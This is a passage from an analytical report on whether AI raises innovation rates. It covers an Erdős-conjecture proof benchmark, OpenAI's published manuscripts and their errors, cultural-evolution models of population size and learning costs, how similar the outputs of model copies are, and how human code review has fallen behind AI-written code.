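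The mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out that companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, responded by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Each was difficult enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time, and could search 476,000 mathematics papers but not the internet.

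GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. This probably reflects a real difference in ability, because Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at those two problems, counting the benchmark run and eight others. The benchmark result alone would be weak evidence.

With larger budgets and several tries, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once. The costs in the table are for successful attempts only.

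| Problem | What it asks | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small the largest of *n* numbers can be if every selection from them has a different sum | Disproof | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Whether graphs that are almost two-colourable can need infinitely many colours | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many different primes divide the sums of pairs from a set | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
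| 548 | Whether a graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Which growth rates are possible for graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The extra attempts were less productive than the benchmark run, which cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem, partly because Astra solved some problems repeatedly. Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving any. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for ten solutions is much lower partly because it covers only problems the model solved.

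The Lean requirement also makes the benchmark harder than ordinary mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof relied on. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still fail the benchmark.

### What kind of innovation is a proof?

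Problem 1, from 1931, is probably the oldest open question that Erdős posed. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every choice of numbers has a different sum, and the largest number is 8. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has the same property, but its largest number is only 7. Erdős asked whether the largest number in a set of *n* such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before 2026 brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes, by constructing a sequence of matrices and deriving the sets from them. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom found it more natural to express it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

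Astra's argument for problem 74 removes edges from a graph in stages until two colours are enough to colour it. It then restores the edges in reverse order and uses a third colour to repair the colouring. Adamczewski and Bloom call this argument elementary. It looks more like a new arrangement of familiar steps than a new tool.

They caution that such judgements take time. Solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in a new way, and even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI systems had solved earlier were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes exceptions for three, including the unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had studied intensively. He chose the 68 conjectures so that a solution would probably contain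 important new ideas, but he does not guarantee that the five solutions he has seen do.

The benchmark can show that a result is correct and was previously unknown, but it cannot classify the result as a modification, a combination or a novel invention, and probably no automatic test can.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, and some families contain several proofs of the same statement. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time.

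If each family answers one of the problems, the model produced a publishable result for about 9 per cent of them. This figure isn't comparable with Astra's 3 per cent on Epoch's benchmark, because OpenAI chose the problems and decided which results were worth publishing, and most manuscripts did not have to pass a check in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called on the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

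OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the release, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because nobody has yet checked most of the manuscripts that lack a Lean proof.

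By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but also expects some serious errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said that their publication began a new era for mathematics.

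A proof in Lean can still leave doubts. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, also allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

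OpenAI announced still larger results on 26 October, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that computers cannot solve certain logical problems much faster than by trying nearly every possibility. Anthropic claimed a disproof on the same day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* says a computer has checked OpenAI's proof in Lean, with a slightly weaker bound that would still refute the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. The review had not reached a verdict by 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). OpenAI also claims a result on Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but outsiders can't assess it because OpenAI has not released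 the 1,147-page proof.

Even if many of these results fail, it would be hard to argue that the models only retrieve information, because a machine-checked proof of a previously unproved statement is new, regardless of where its ideas came from. But the results also fit part of what Gopnik and her colleagues argued. The strongest evidence comes from a field in which a computer can detect a model's errors, and this feedback supplies some of the contact with reality that text alone lacks.

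### Other sciences

There is much less evidence of invention where a computer cannot check the answer. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, at least part of the discovery was in the model's context before it began work, and Claude cannot be credited with the whole discovery, though it may still have contributed.

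In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues compared AI agents directly with human researchers by giving the agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that running experiments competently is not enough to produce a finding that experts accept. They also suggest that an evaluator like AlphaEvolve's would be difficult to write for an open-ended research question.

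AI laboratories also publish estimates of how much of their own research their models do. These estimates measure the models' share of the work, not the number of new ideas it produces.

### Who asks the questions?

In all the tests described so far, people chose the questions or could have chosen them. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not the ability to find them, for which Erdős was just as famous. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what the important lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger one) should say than to prove them. A system that writes a long proof has to find some lemmas for itself, so the difference between solving problems and finding them is one of degree.

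OpenAI's manuscripts may contain evidence of models choosing their own questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions about this and has not published the prompts.

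A new concept or field of research adds to the list of things that people can look for, but none of the cultural models includes this kind of invention. Novel invention in Lewis and Laland's simulation means finding one of 10 simple starting points that already exist, and participants in Yaman and colleagues' experiment searched a list that the researchers had written. These models therefore can't be used to estimate how much it would matter if AI systems became good at inventing new concepts or fields.

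### Which innovation rates have risen?

AI systems have made the clearest gains in modification, in fields where a computer can easily score every attempt. These include algorithms, scheduling, circuit and compiler design, and the search for certain mathematical objects. Combination has measurably increased in mathematics. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, while the other models Epoch AI tested under the same conditions solved none. For biology and open-ended AI research, we found individual claims but no comparable counts. No measurement isolates novel invention in any field.

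An innovation rate counts new traits over time, so a success rate per attempt does not measure it either. At $10,000 per solution, $10 million would pay for 1,000 solutions, but Bloom's website listed only 652 open problems in August, and repeated attempts at most of the hardest ones failed. The innovation rate would soon fall unless someone kept supplying problems the models could solve.

Nobody has published a human baseline for the same period either. Mathematicians might have solved one or two of the 68 conjectures in those months, or none. Without that baseline, nobody can say by what factor AI has raised the innovation rate, even in mathematics. There is also no figure for how many of the new results other researchers have used to produce further ones, which is what *b* would have to measure.

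## Do many copies of one model count as a large population?

A group can produce more inventions by adding members, even if no member becomes more inventive. AI companies can add instances as fast as they can add computing power, and better software lets the same machines run more of them. In models of human culture, a larger population invents more and loses less knowledge. Extra copies of an AI model bring only part of this benefit, because the weights already preserve the model's knowledge. The copies help mainly by making more attempts, but instances of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. How many independent innovators a thousand copies equal depends on how differently they think and what the group is trying to do.

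### Why larger groups keep harder skills

Henrich (2004) built the model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain Tasmania's simple technology. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools, but these disappear from the archaeological record between 4,000 and 3,000 years ago.

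Each of the model's N learners copies the best member of the previous generation and typically falls short by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Learners also make different guesses and mistakes, and β measures how widely their results spread. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2011) describes α as systematic error and β as random noise that occasionally makes a learner better than the teacher.

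Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the upper side. In a group of N people, the best member is then on average β ln N more skilled than the average member. Learners who copy that person lose α, but the long upper tail gives back 0.577β on average. In each generation, average skill therefore changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves only if the number of learners exceeds

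N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Suppose, using invented values, that β is 1 and that α is 8 for a hard skill, such as making bone-tipped arrows, and 5 for an easier one. The hard skill then needs at least 1,674 learners and the easier one 83.

| Number of learners | Change in the hard skill per generation | Change in the easier skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | −3.04 | −0.04 |
| 800 | −0.74 | +2.26 |
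| 4,000 | +0.87 | +3.87 |
| 1,000,000 | +6.39 | +9.39 |

Henrich estimates that Tasmania's population of 4,000 included about 800 learners, counting only adults of one sex who were young enough to take up new practices. With the values above, a group that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800 gradually loses the hard skill while still improving the easier one. Henrich thinks something similar happened in Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer as other technologies disappeared. Letting some learners copy their parents instead of the best teacher slows the change but doesn't alter the threshold.

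In this formula, the change per generation depends only on the logarithm of population size, so each tenfold increase in population adds the same amount, 2.3β. Population size has a much stronger effect in the steady-state formula of Kolodny and colleagues, where the number of major inventions grows with the square of the population, though the two formulas measure different things.

### Experiments with groups

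According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues supports Henrich. In each generation, learners practised complex tasks such as tying knots after observing either one or five people from the previous generation. Those who observed five people did markedly better.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, got a different result with 543 students who made paper planes. Over eight generations, participants looked at planes made by one, two or four members of the previous generation and then built their own. With one plane to copy, flight distance increased by 1.21 metres from the first generation to the last. With two it increased by 0.22 metres and with four it fell by 0.23 metres, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

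The larger groups started with better planes to copy, but the more planes participants saw, the less closely their own resembled the earlier ones. Fay and colleagues suspect that seeing several designs at once overloads working memory, although the planes in larger groups also had more folds, which may have made them harder to copy.

The two experiments can be reconciled because only one let participants choose whom to learn from. Muthukrishna's participants knew how well each person had done and mostly chose to study the best, while Fay and colleagues made everyone look at every plane. Henrich's model assumes that learners can identify the best teacher and ignore the rest, so the paper-plane experiment shows what happens when that assumption fails. An AI instance can easily read four designs, but the output of thousands of instances would overload its context too.

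Fay and colleagues also cite a review of the archaeological record that disputes the Tasmanian case. Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but continued to make more complex things such as canoes and clothes. The model may still be sound even if its best-known example is wrong.

It also matters who can see whose work. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had groups of six people develop a virtual medicine by mixing three ingredients at a time. Some mixtures yielded a new ingredient, which made better mixtures possible. Discoveries followed two paths, and nobody could get past the third ingredient on either path without the third ingredient from the other. In fully connected groups, all six members saw each other's results after every trial. Partly connected groups were split into three pairs, with occasional visits between pairs.

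| Share of groups that found | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| The third ingredient on path A | 50 per cent | 91.7 per cent |
| The third ingredient on path B | 33.3 per cent | 66.7 per cent |
| Both | 0 per cent | 58.3 per cent |

Fully connected groups were ahead at first. Their members copied successful mixtures so quickly that everyone was soon working on the same path. These groups reached their best solution after an average of 35 of the 72 trials. The partly connected groups were slower, but had two lines of work to combine when the pairs met.

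This experiment leaves out a drawback of separation. Copying was easy in it, whereas small isolated groups in the real world lose knowledge more often. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) concluded from a model that an intermediate level of fragmentation produces the most culture for a population of a given size. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments, likewise reports that cumulative culture is more likely in larger or partly connected groups.

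Simulations by Creanza and colleagues give some idea of how much contact is needed to make a difference. When migrants moved very rarely between two groups of 25, each arrival set off a burst of new combinations that later faded. More frequent migration raised the repertoire permanently. In a run with three groups, very frequent migration made their cultures nearly identical, but the repertoires still grew because, unlike Derex and Boyd's participants, nobody in this model abandons one line of invention for a more profitable one.

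AI systems can tolerate more separation than people can, because a team of agents that works alone doesn't lose what it has saved. But separation helps only if the teams take different paths. Five of Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups failed to find both third ingredients, and in three of these the pairs had all taken the same path. If three pairs each choose between two paths by tossing a coin, all three choose the same one 25 per cent of the time. If they share a preference for path A and each choose it 80 per cent of the time, this rises to 52 per cent. Copies of one model are likely to share such preferences.

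### How much is another copy worth?

Henrich notes that α and β are both zero when replication is perfect, so learners lose nothing but never surpass their teacher. Copying a file of weights is perfect replication. New ideas have to come from differences between running instances, which arise because the instances have different contexts and their words are usually sampled partly at random.

When instances pass on knowledge imperfectly, as in short notes, Henrich's formula implies that a skill needs many more learners if those learners vary less. The hard skill in the example needed 1,674 learners when β was 1. If learners vary only half as much (β = 0.5), it needs about 5 million.

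Statistics offers a more direct way to discount copies. Suppose that N instances each estimate some quantity, that their errors all have variance σ², and that the errors of any two instances have correlation r. If r is 0, one instance's error tells us nothing about another's, and if r is 1, they always err alike. The variance of their average estimate is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

For n independent estimators, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives an effective population size of

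n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

When r is 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about 10 independent estimators, and so are a million, because n cannot exceed 1/r.

The formula describes averages of correlated estimates, which are useful for forecasting, but it does not carry over to invention, which usually requires one very good idea. Suppose each instance proposes a design and a reliable test picks the best. The quality of each design has a part that all copies share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every design equally, so the test can only choose among the individual parts. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best design's lead over the average is √(1 − r) times what it would be if the designs were independent. This smaller lead can then be converted into the number of independent designers who would achieve it.

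| Correlation r | What 1,000 copies are worth for averaging | What 1,000 copies are worth for finding the best design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 570 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 55 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | about 4 |

Moderate similarity between copies therefore removes nearly all the benefit of pooling their judgments, but much less of the benefit of having them produce many designs and using a good test to pick the best. The right-hand column is an average over many problems, though. On any single problem, all copies share the same strengths and weaknesses, and if the shared part is poor enough, even the best of 1,000 designs may be useless.

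### How similar are the ideas of language models?

These formulas require a value of r for inventions, which is difficult to measure. Researchers have instead measured how similar model-written texts are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists to score how similar the answers were. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical answers score 1.

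In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. A sampling method intended to increase variety made little difference, with 61 per cent of pairs of answers still above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models compared. Two versions of the Qwen model proposed the same slogan, word for word, for a page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining different models may not add real diversity, although they cannot say why the models agree, because companies keep their training data secret.

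Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a high score does not mean two answers contain the same idea, because any two answers to one request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. But neither team collected answers from people, which are needed to tell whether a group of models is less varied than a human group.

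Counting ideas avoids some of these problems. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model record what each answer compared time to. They then calculated an effective number of ideas,

e^H, where H = −Σ p × ln p

and p is the share of each comparison. Three equally common ideas give an effective number of 3, and adding a few rare ones barely changes it.

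| | All 750 answers | The 617 answers with a single metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Share that compared time to a river | 80.5 per cent | 85.1 per cent |
| Effective number of ideas | 6.23 | 1.86 |
| Different comparisons found | 37 | 11 |

By one measure, the hundreds of answers were therefore less diverse than a set of two equally common ideas, although they contained 11 different ideas. The hundredth copy adds almost nothing to what we know about the typical answer, but it may still provide a rare idea.

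Another 132 answers listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in these lists. The lists came mostly from five of the models, so differences between models may partly explain this. Still, the result suggests that asking one instance for ten ideas could produce more variety than asking ten instances for one each. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity of answers. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the figures in the table probably show less variety than is typical.

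### Shared mistakes and repeated attempts

Agreement among copies is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose each of five checkers overlooks a certain kind of error 20 per cent of the time. Five independent checkers would all overlook such an error about once in 3,000 cases, but five with exactly the same blind spots would all overlook it in one case out of five. The second group costs as much to run as the first but catches no more of these errors than a single checker would.

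A similar problem limits repeated attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p were 7 per cent for every problem, 50 attempts at any one of them would almost certainly produce a solution. GPT-6 Astra's record on the Erdős conjectures does not seem to fit that assumption. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five conjectures it solved at least once, but failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others, about three for each. Overall, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7 per cent. If every attempt had had that chance of success, Astra should have solved 11 or 12 of the 56.

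Repetition did help with the three conjectures that Astra solved only in some attempts, but larger budgets also contributed, so repetition may not explain all of the success. The pattern also doesn't show how much copies think alike. Mathematicians had failed at the same conjectures, and a problem can be too hard for many independent thinkers as well as for many copies.

### Adding agents to one task

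When copies divide up a task and talk to each other instead of working separately, they have to coordinate. Eight copies form 28 pairs that might need to exchange information, and 100 copies form 4,950.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with teams in controlled experiments. The researchers gave every system the same tools, prompts and amount of computation, so that teams could not win by using more of it. They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. There were four kinds of team: agents that worked independently, agents under a central coordinator, agents that communicated directly, and a mixture of these. More capable models did better in every arrangement. Whether a team helped depended on how well its coordination suited the task, and a poor match lowered performance.

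Coordination also adds work in software development. In the experiments in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents built web applications in teams of different sizes. Adding agents reduced the amount of text each one had to process until the team reached about eight agents. Beyond that, the amount per agent rose again, while the team's total kept growing throughout. These results measure the amount of text processed, not the quality of the software or the number of new ideas, so a larger team could still be worthwhile if it found something that a smaller one missed.

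### Rules for who learns what

Coordination can also make similar agents more useful to each other. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) looked for communication rules that help a group discover more. They used a version of Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players combine elements to make new ones, such as water and fire to make steam. Ten simulated agents start with water, fire, earth and air, and each tries one combination per step for 150 steps. The group's score is the number of elements, out of 720, that at least one agent has found.

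A transmission rule is a program that determines at each step which agents receive reports of which earlier attempts. A recipient may use the reported elements in its next attempt, but permanently acquires only what it makes itself. Each agent can take in at most 20 reports per step. The agents choose combinations roughly as human players do. Because they all start out the same, apart from small random differences in how they value each element, the experiment comes close to testing what a group of copies can do.

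Colas and colleagues began with five simple rules:

- no sharing at all
- sharing within fixed pairs
- sharing within pairs, with visits to other pairs
- sharing along a random network
- sending each agent 20 reports chosen at random

After 150 steps, groups under these rules had found between 66 and 70 elements. Sharing by itself was almost worthless.

The researchers then had a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, write and revise rules, much as AlphaEvolve improves programs. They ran five separate searches, keeping every working rule in an archive and scoring each over 30 simulated games. The best rules from these searches beat the best simple rule by 33 per cent on average, and the most successful of them beat it by 37 per cent.

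To find out why, Colas and colleagues replayed the top rules with the same senders, recipients and timing, but chose the content of each report at random. The average score fell from 88 elements to 67, about what agents achieve with no communication. The number of reports that agents received was unrelated to the score. A good network helped only if the rule also accounted for what each agent already knew.

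Under the best rules, agents mostly received discoveries that they lacked and that few agents had made. Recent discoveries were especially valuable. Several rules divided the agents into groups that specialised in different branches of the game, and some of these increased the exchange of findings between groups later on. Under one rule, agents also received information about failed combinations if they had the ingredients to repeat them. This may not explain the rule's success, because across about 1,000 other rules, targeting failures in this way was associated with lower scores.

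Colas and colleagues interpret their results as support for working apart first and sharing later, as in Derex and Boyd's experiment, but the evidence for this is weak. Better rules were associated with slightly less diversity of knowledge early in the game and slightly more towards the end. That looks more like sharing first and working apart later, and both correlations were close to 0.1.

The rules also worked for groups they had not been designed for. They improved on the simple rules by 17 per cent with 6 agents and by 49 per cent with 20, which suggests that good routing becomes more valuable as a group grows. Agents run by a language model gained 16 per cent. But 20 agents are still very few by the standards of AI companies, the game has fixed recipes, and nobody has yet tried the rules on human groups. The rules also require a central program with access to all of each agent's knowledge.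 This would be hard to arrange for people, but the contexts and saved notes of AI instances are already text that a computer can search.

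## Is invention now the scarce factor, or is it testing, choosing and learning?

If a thousand copies of a model can each propose a design and a computer can store every proposal, a shortage of new designs may no longer limit the growth of knowledge. Someone still has to test the designs, choose between them and learn to use the best. Lewis and Laland encountered this problem in their simulation at settings where groups lost very little.

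### When almost nothing gets lost

When the simulated groups modified their traits often and rarely lost any, they developed what Lewis and Laland call a "diverse but low utility culture", in which the population never adopts one best way of doing anything. Lewis and Laland attribute the traits' low utility to the lack of loss, not to modification itself.

Loss is the simulation's only filter, with less useful traits more likely to disappear. In the main runs, a group with a loss rate of 0.4 loses two traits for every three it creates. At 0.2 it loses one for every four, so it keeps about three-quarters of the traits it creates. A modification is as likely to worsen a trait as to improve it, so many surviving traits are less useful than the ones they came from. The filter is also weak, since a trait half as useful as another is only twice as likely to be lost next.

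The finding concerns the worst traits in the repertoire. In general, cultures that lost less had more useful traits on average, and their best traits were far better. But a newcomer would have had to find the good designs among many bad ones. People who use an archive that never deletes anything face the same task. Selection then has to come from tests or from readers' choices.

Mesoudi found a related problem in a model where newcomers copy either the best available version of each trait or everything from the most successful person. Copying everything from one person led to a lower final level of culture, because poor traits spread along with the good ones that made the person successful. Later traits built on the poor ones, so nobody could replace them. Making invention easier could lower the final level further, since one successful person could then invent several traits in a lifetime,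 some of them bad.

Copying a model's weights resembles the second rule because it passes on the model's faults along with its skills. Easier invention gives each model more of both. Mesoudi suggests that anonymous peer review may protect science from this problem because reviewers judge each idea separately from its author's reputation.

### When learning takes up all the time there is

Even a culture made up only of good traits can become too large to learn. Mesoudi points out that people usually have to learn the knowledge they are building on before they can add to it. British students learn mathematics in roughly the order in which people discovered it, from arithmetic at about 5 to calculus at 16 to 18, and even master's students learn no mathematics discovered after about 1900. He also cites an analysis by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that the age at which scientists and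 inventors were most likely to make a major contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000, because training took longer.

To study the consequences, Mesoudi changed one assumption in Henrich's model. Henrich's formula sets what learners lose in copying (α) against the spread of their results (β). Neither depends on how skilled people already are, so a skill that improves at all improves forever. Mesoudi instead lets the typical loss grow in proportion to the average skill of the previous generation, *z*, since there is more to learn and more to get wrong. The change per generation becomes

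−αz + β(0.577 + ln N)

Improvement stops when this equals zero, which gives a maximum of

z = β(0.577 + ln N) / α

For one run, Mesoudi set N to 100, α to 0.2 and β to 0.05, which puts the maximum at about 1.3. Each generation closes a fifth of the remaining gap to that maximum, so a population starting from zero reaches nine-tenths of it in about ten generations. The next table shows how the maximum changes with other values.

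| Learners, N | Learning cost, α | Maximum skill |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 13 |
| 100 | 0 | no maximum; grows by 0.26 per generation |

Halving the effort required to learn doubles the maximum. Adding learners would have the same effect only if the population grew from 100 to about 17,800.

In a second model, Mesoudi gives each person a lifetime budget of effort, λ. Copying a trait costs c, an attempt at invention costs i, and people have to master earlier traits before later ones. Accumulation ends when copying leaves too little effort for even one attempt at invention, which happens at about

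(λ − i) / c

traits. With a budget of 1,000, a copying cost of 5 and an invention cost of 10, that is 198 traits. Cutting the cost of invention to 6 raises the limit by less than one trait, whereas cutting the cost of copying to 2.5 doubles it to 396.

When Mesoudi let the effort required for invention and learning fall as knowledge accumulated, the culture grew slowly at first, then rapidly, and finally levelled off. Reducing the effort of invention made the rapid growth start earlier than an equal reduction in the effort of learning did. In these models, the effort of invention mainly affects how fast a culture approaches its limit, while the effort of learning mainly affects how high that limit is.

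The people in Mesoudi's model all follow a single line of knowledge, as he acknowledges. Real researchers specialise, so a society can know far more than any of its members. But specialists in different fields find it harder to combine their ideas, and each field can still grow beyond what one person has time to learn.

### Which learning costs AI removes

Mesoudi did not let the effort of learning fall to zero, because accumulation would then continue without limit. For knowledge in a model's weights, that effort is now close to zero. A new instance can use everything the model learned in training as soon as it starts, without the years of study a person would need. If the training covered two fields that no human expert has time to master together, every instance can draw on both.

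Developers pay to train a model only once, whereas human societies have to pay for each person's education. If a million instances use the same weights, each accounts for a millionth of the training cost.

Discoveries made after training take more context to use, because every instance that needs one has to read about it. Suppose a context holds a million tokens and a useful description of a discovery takes 500. Then 2,000 descriptions leave no room for the task. Search software can select a few relevant descriptions, but it may leave out one the instance needed to combine with the others. The context acts like the effort budget in Mesoudi's second model until the developer trains a new model on the discoveries.

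The time and effort people need to learn things have changed least. AI systems may reduce them by explaining things, as print and the internet did, but no one can copy an understanding of algebra into another person's head. When people have to judge an AI system's work or decide what to do with it, Mesoudi's limit may still hold them back, even if it no longer limits the systems that produce new knowledge.

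### Code that nobody has time to review

Software companies keep records of both writing and reviewing code, so their data show what happens when production speeds up and checking does not. Developers usually propose a change to shared code in a pull request, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

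The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of co-workers in the same months. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. They found no sign that developers had simply split their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request became larger.

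| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1× | 3.1× |
| Developers who review | 1× | 1.5× |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1× | 2.0× |
| Share with any human review | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Share with a written human comment | 39 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19 per cent | 84 per cent |

Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests without any human review rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. The attention each reviewer gave hardly increased, and the company kept up by relying on automated reviewers and quick approvals.

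Two measures gave no sign that quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If automated reviewers catch mistakes as well as people do, the company may have lost little. But He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also gave developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects, so its gains are probably larger than usual.

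Other evidence suggests that human review is becoming less common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects, although people may have looked at some without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few highly active contributors may account for it.

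Automated review does not remove the need for judgement either. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 per cent of developers reported checking whether AI comments on pull requests were valid. Using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty with the volume of code, but the survey can't establish cause, since teams with too much to review may be more likely to use AI.

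### From code to software that people use

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and releasing a program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

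| What the developers produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits thus rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further work, such as review. If code increases by a factor A and later work by a factor R, the output of the next stage increases by

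[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

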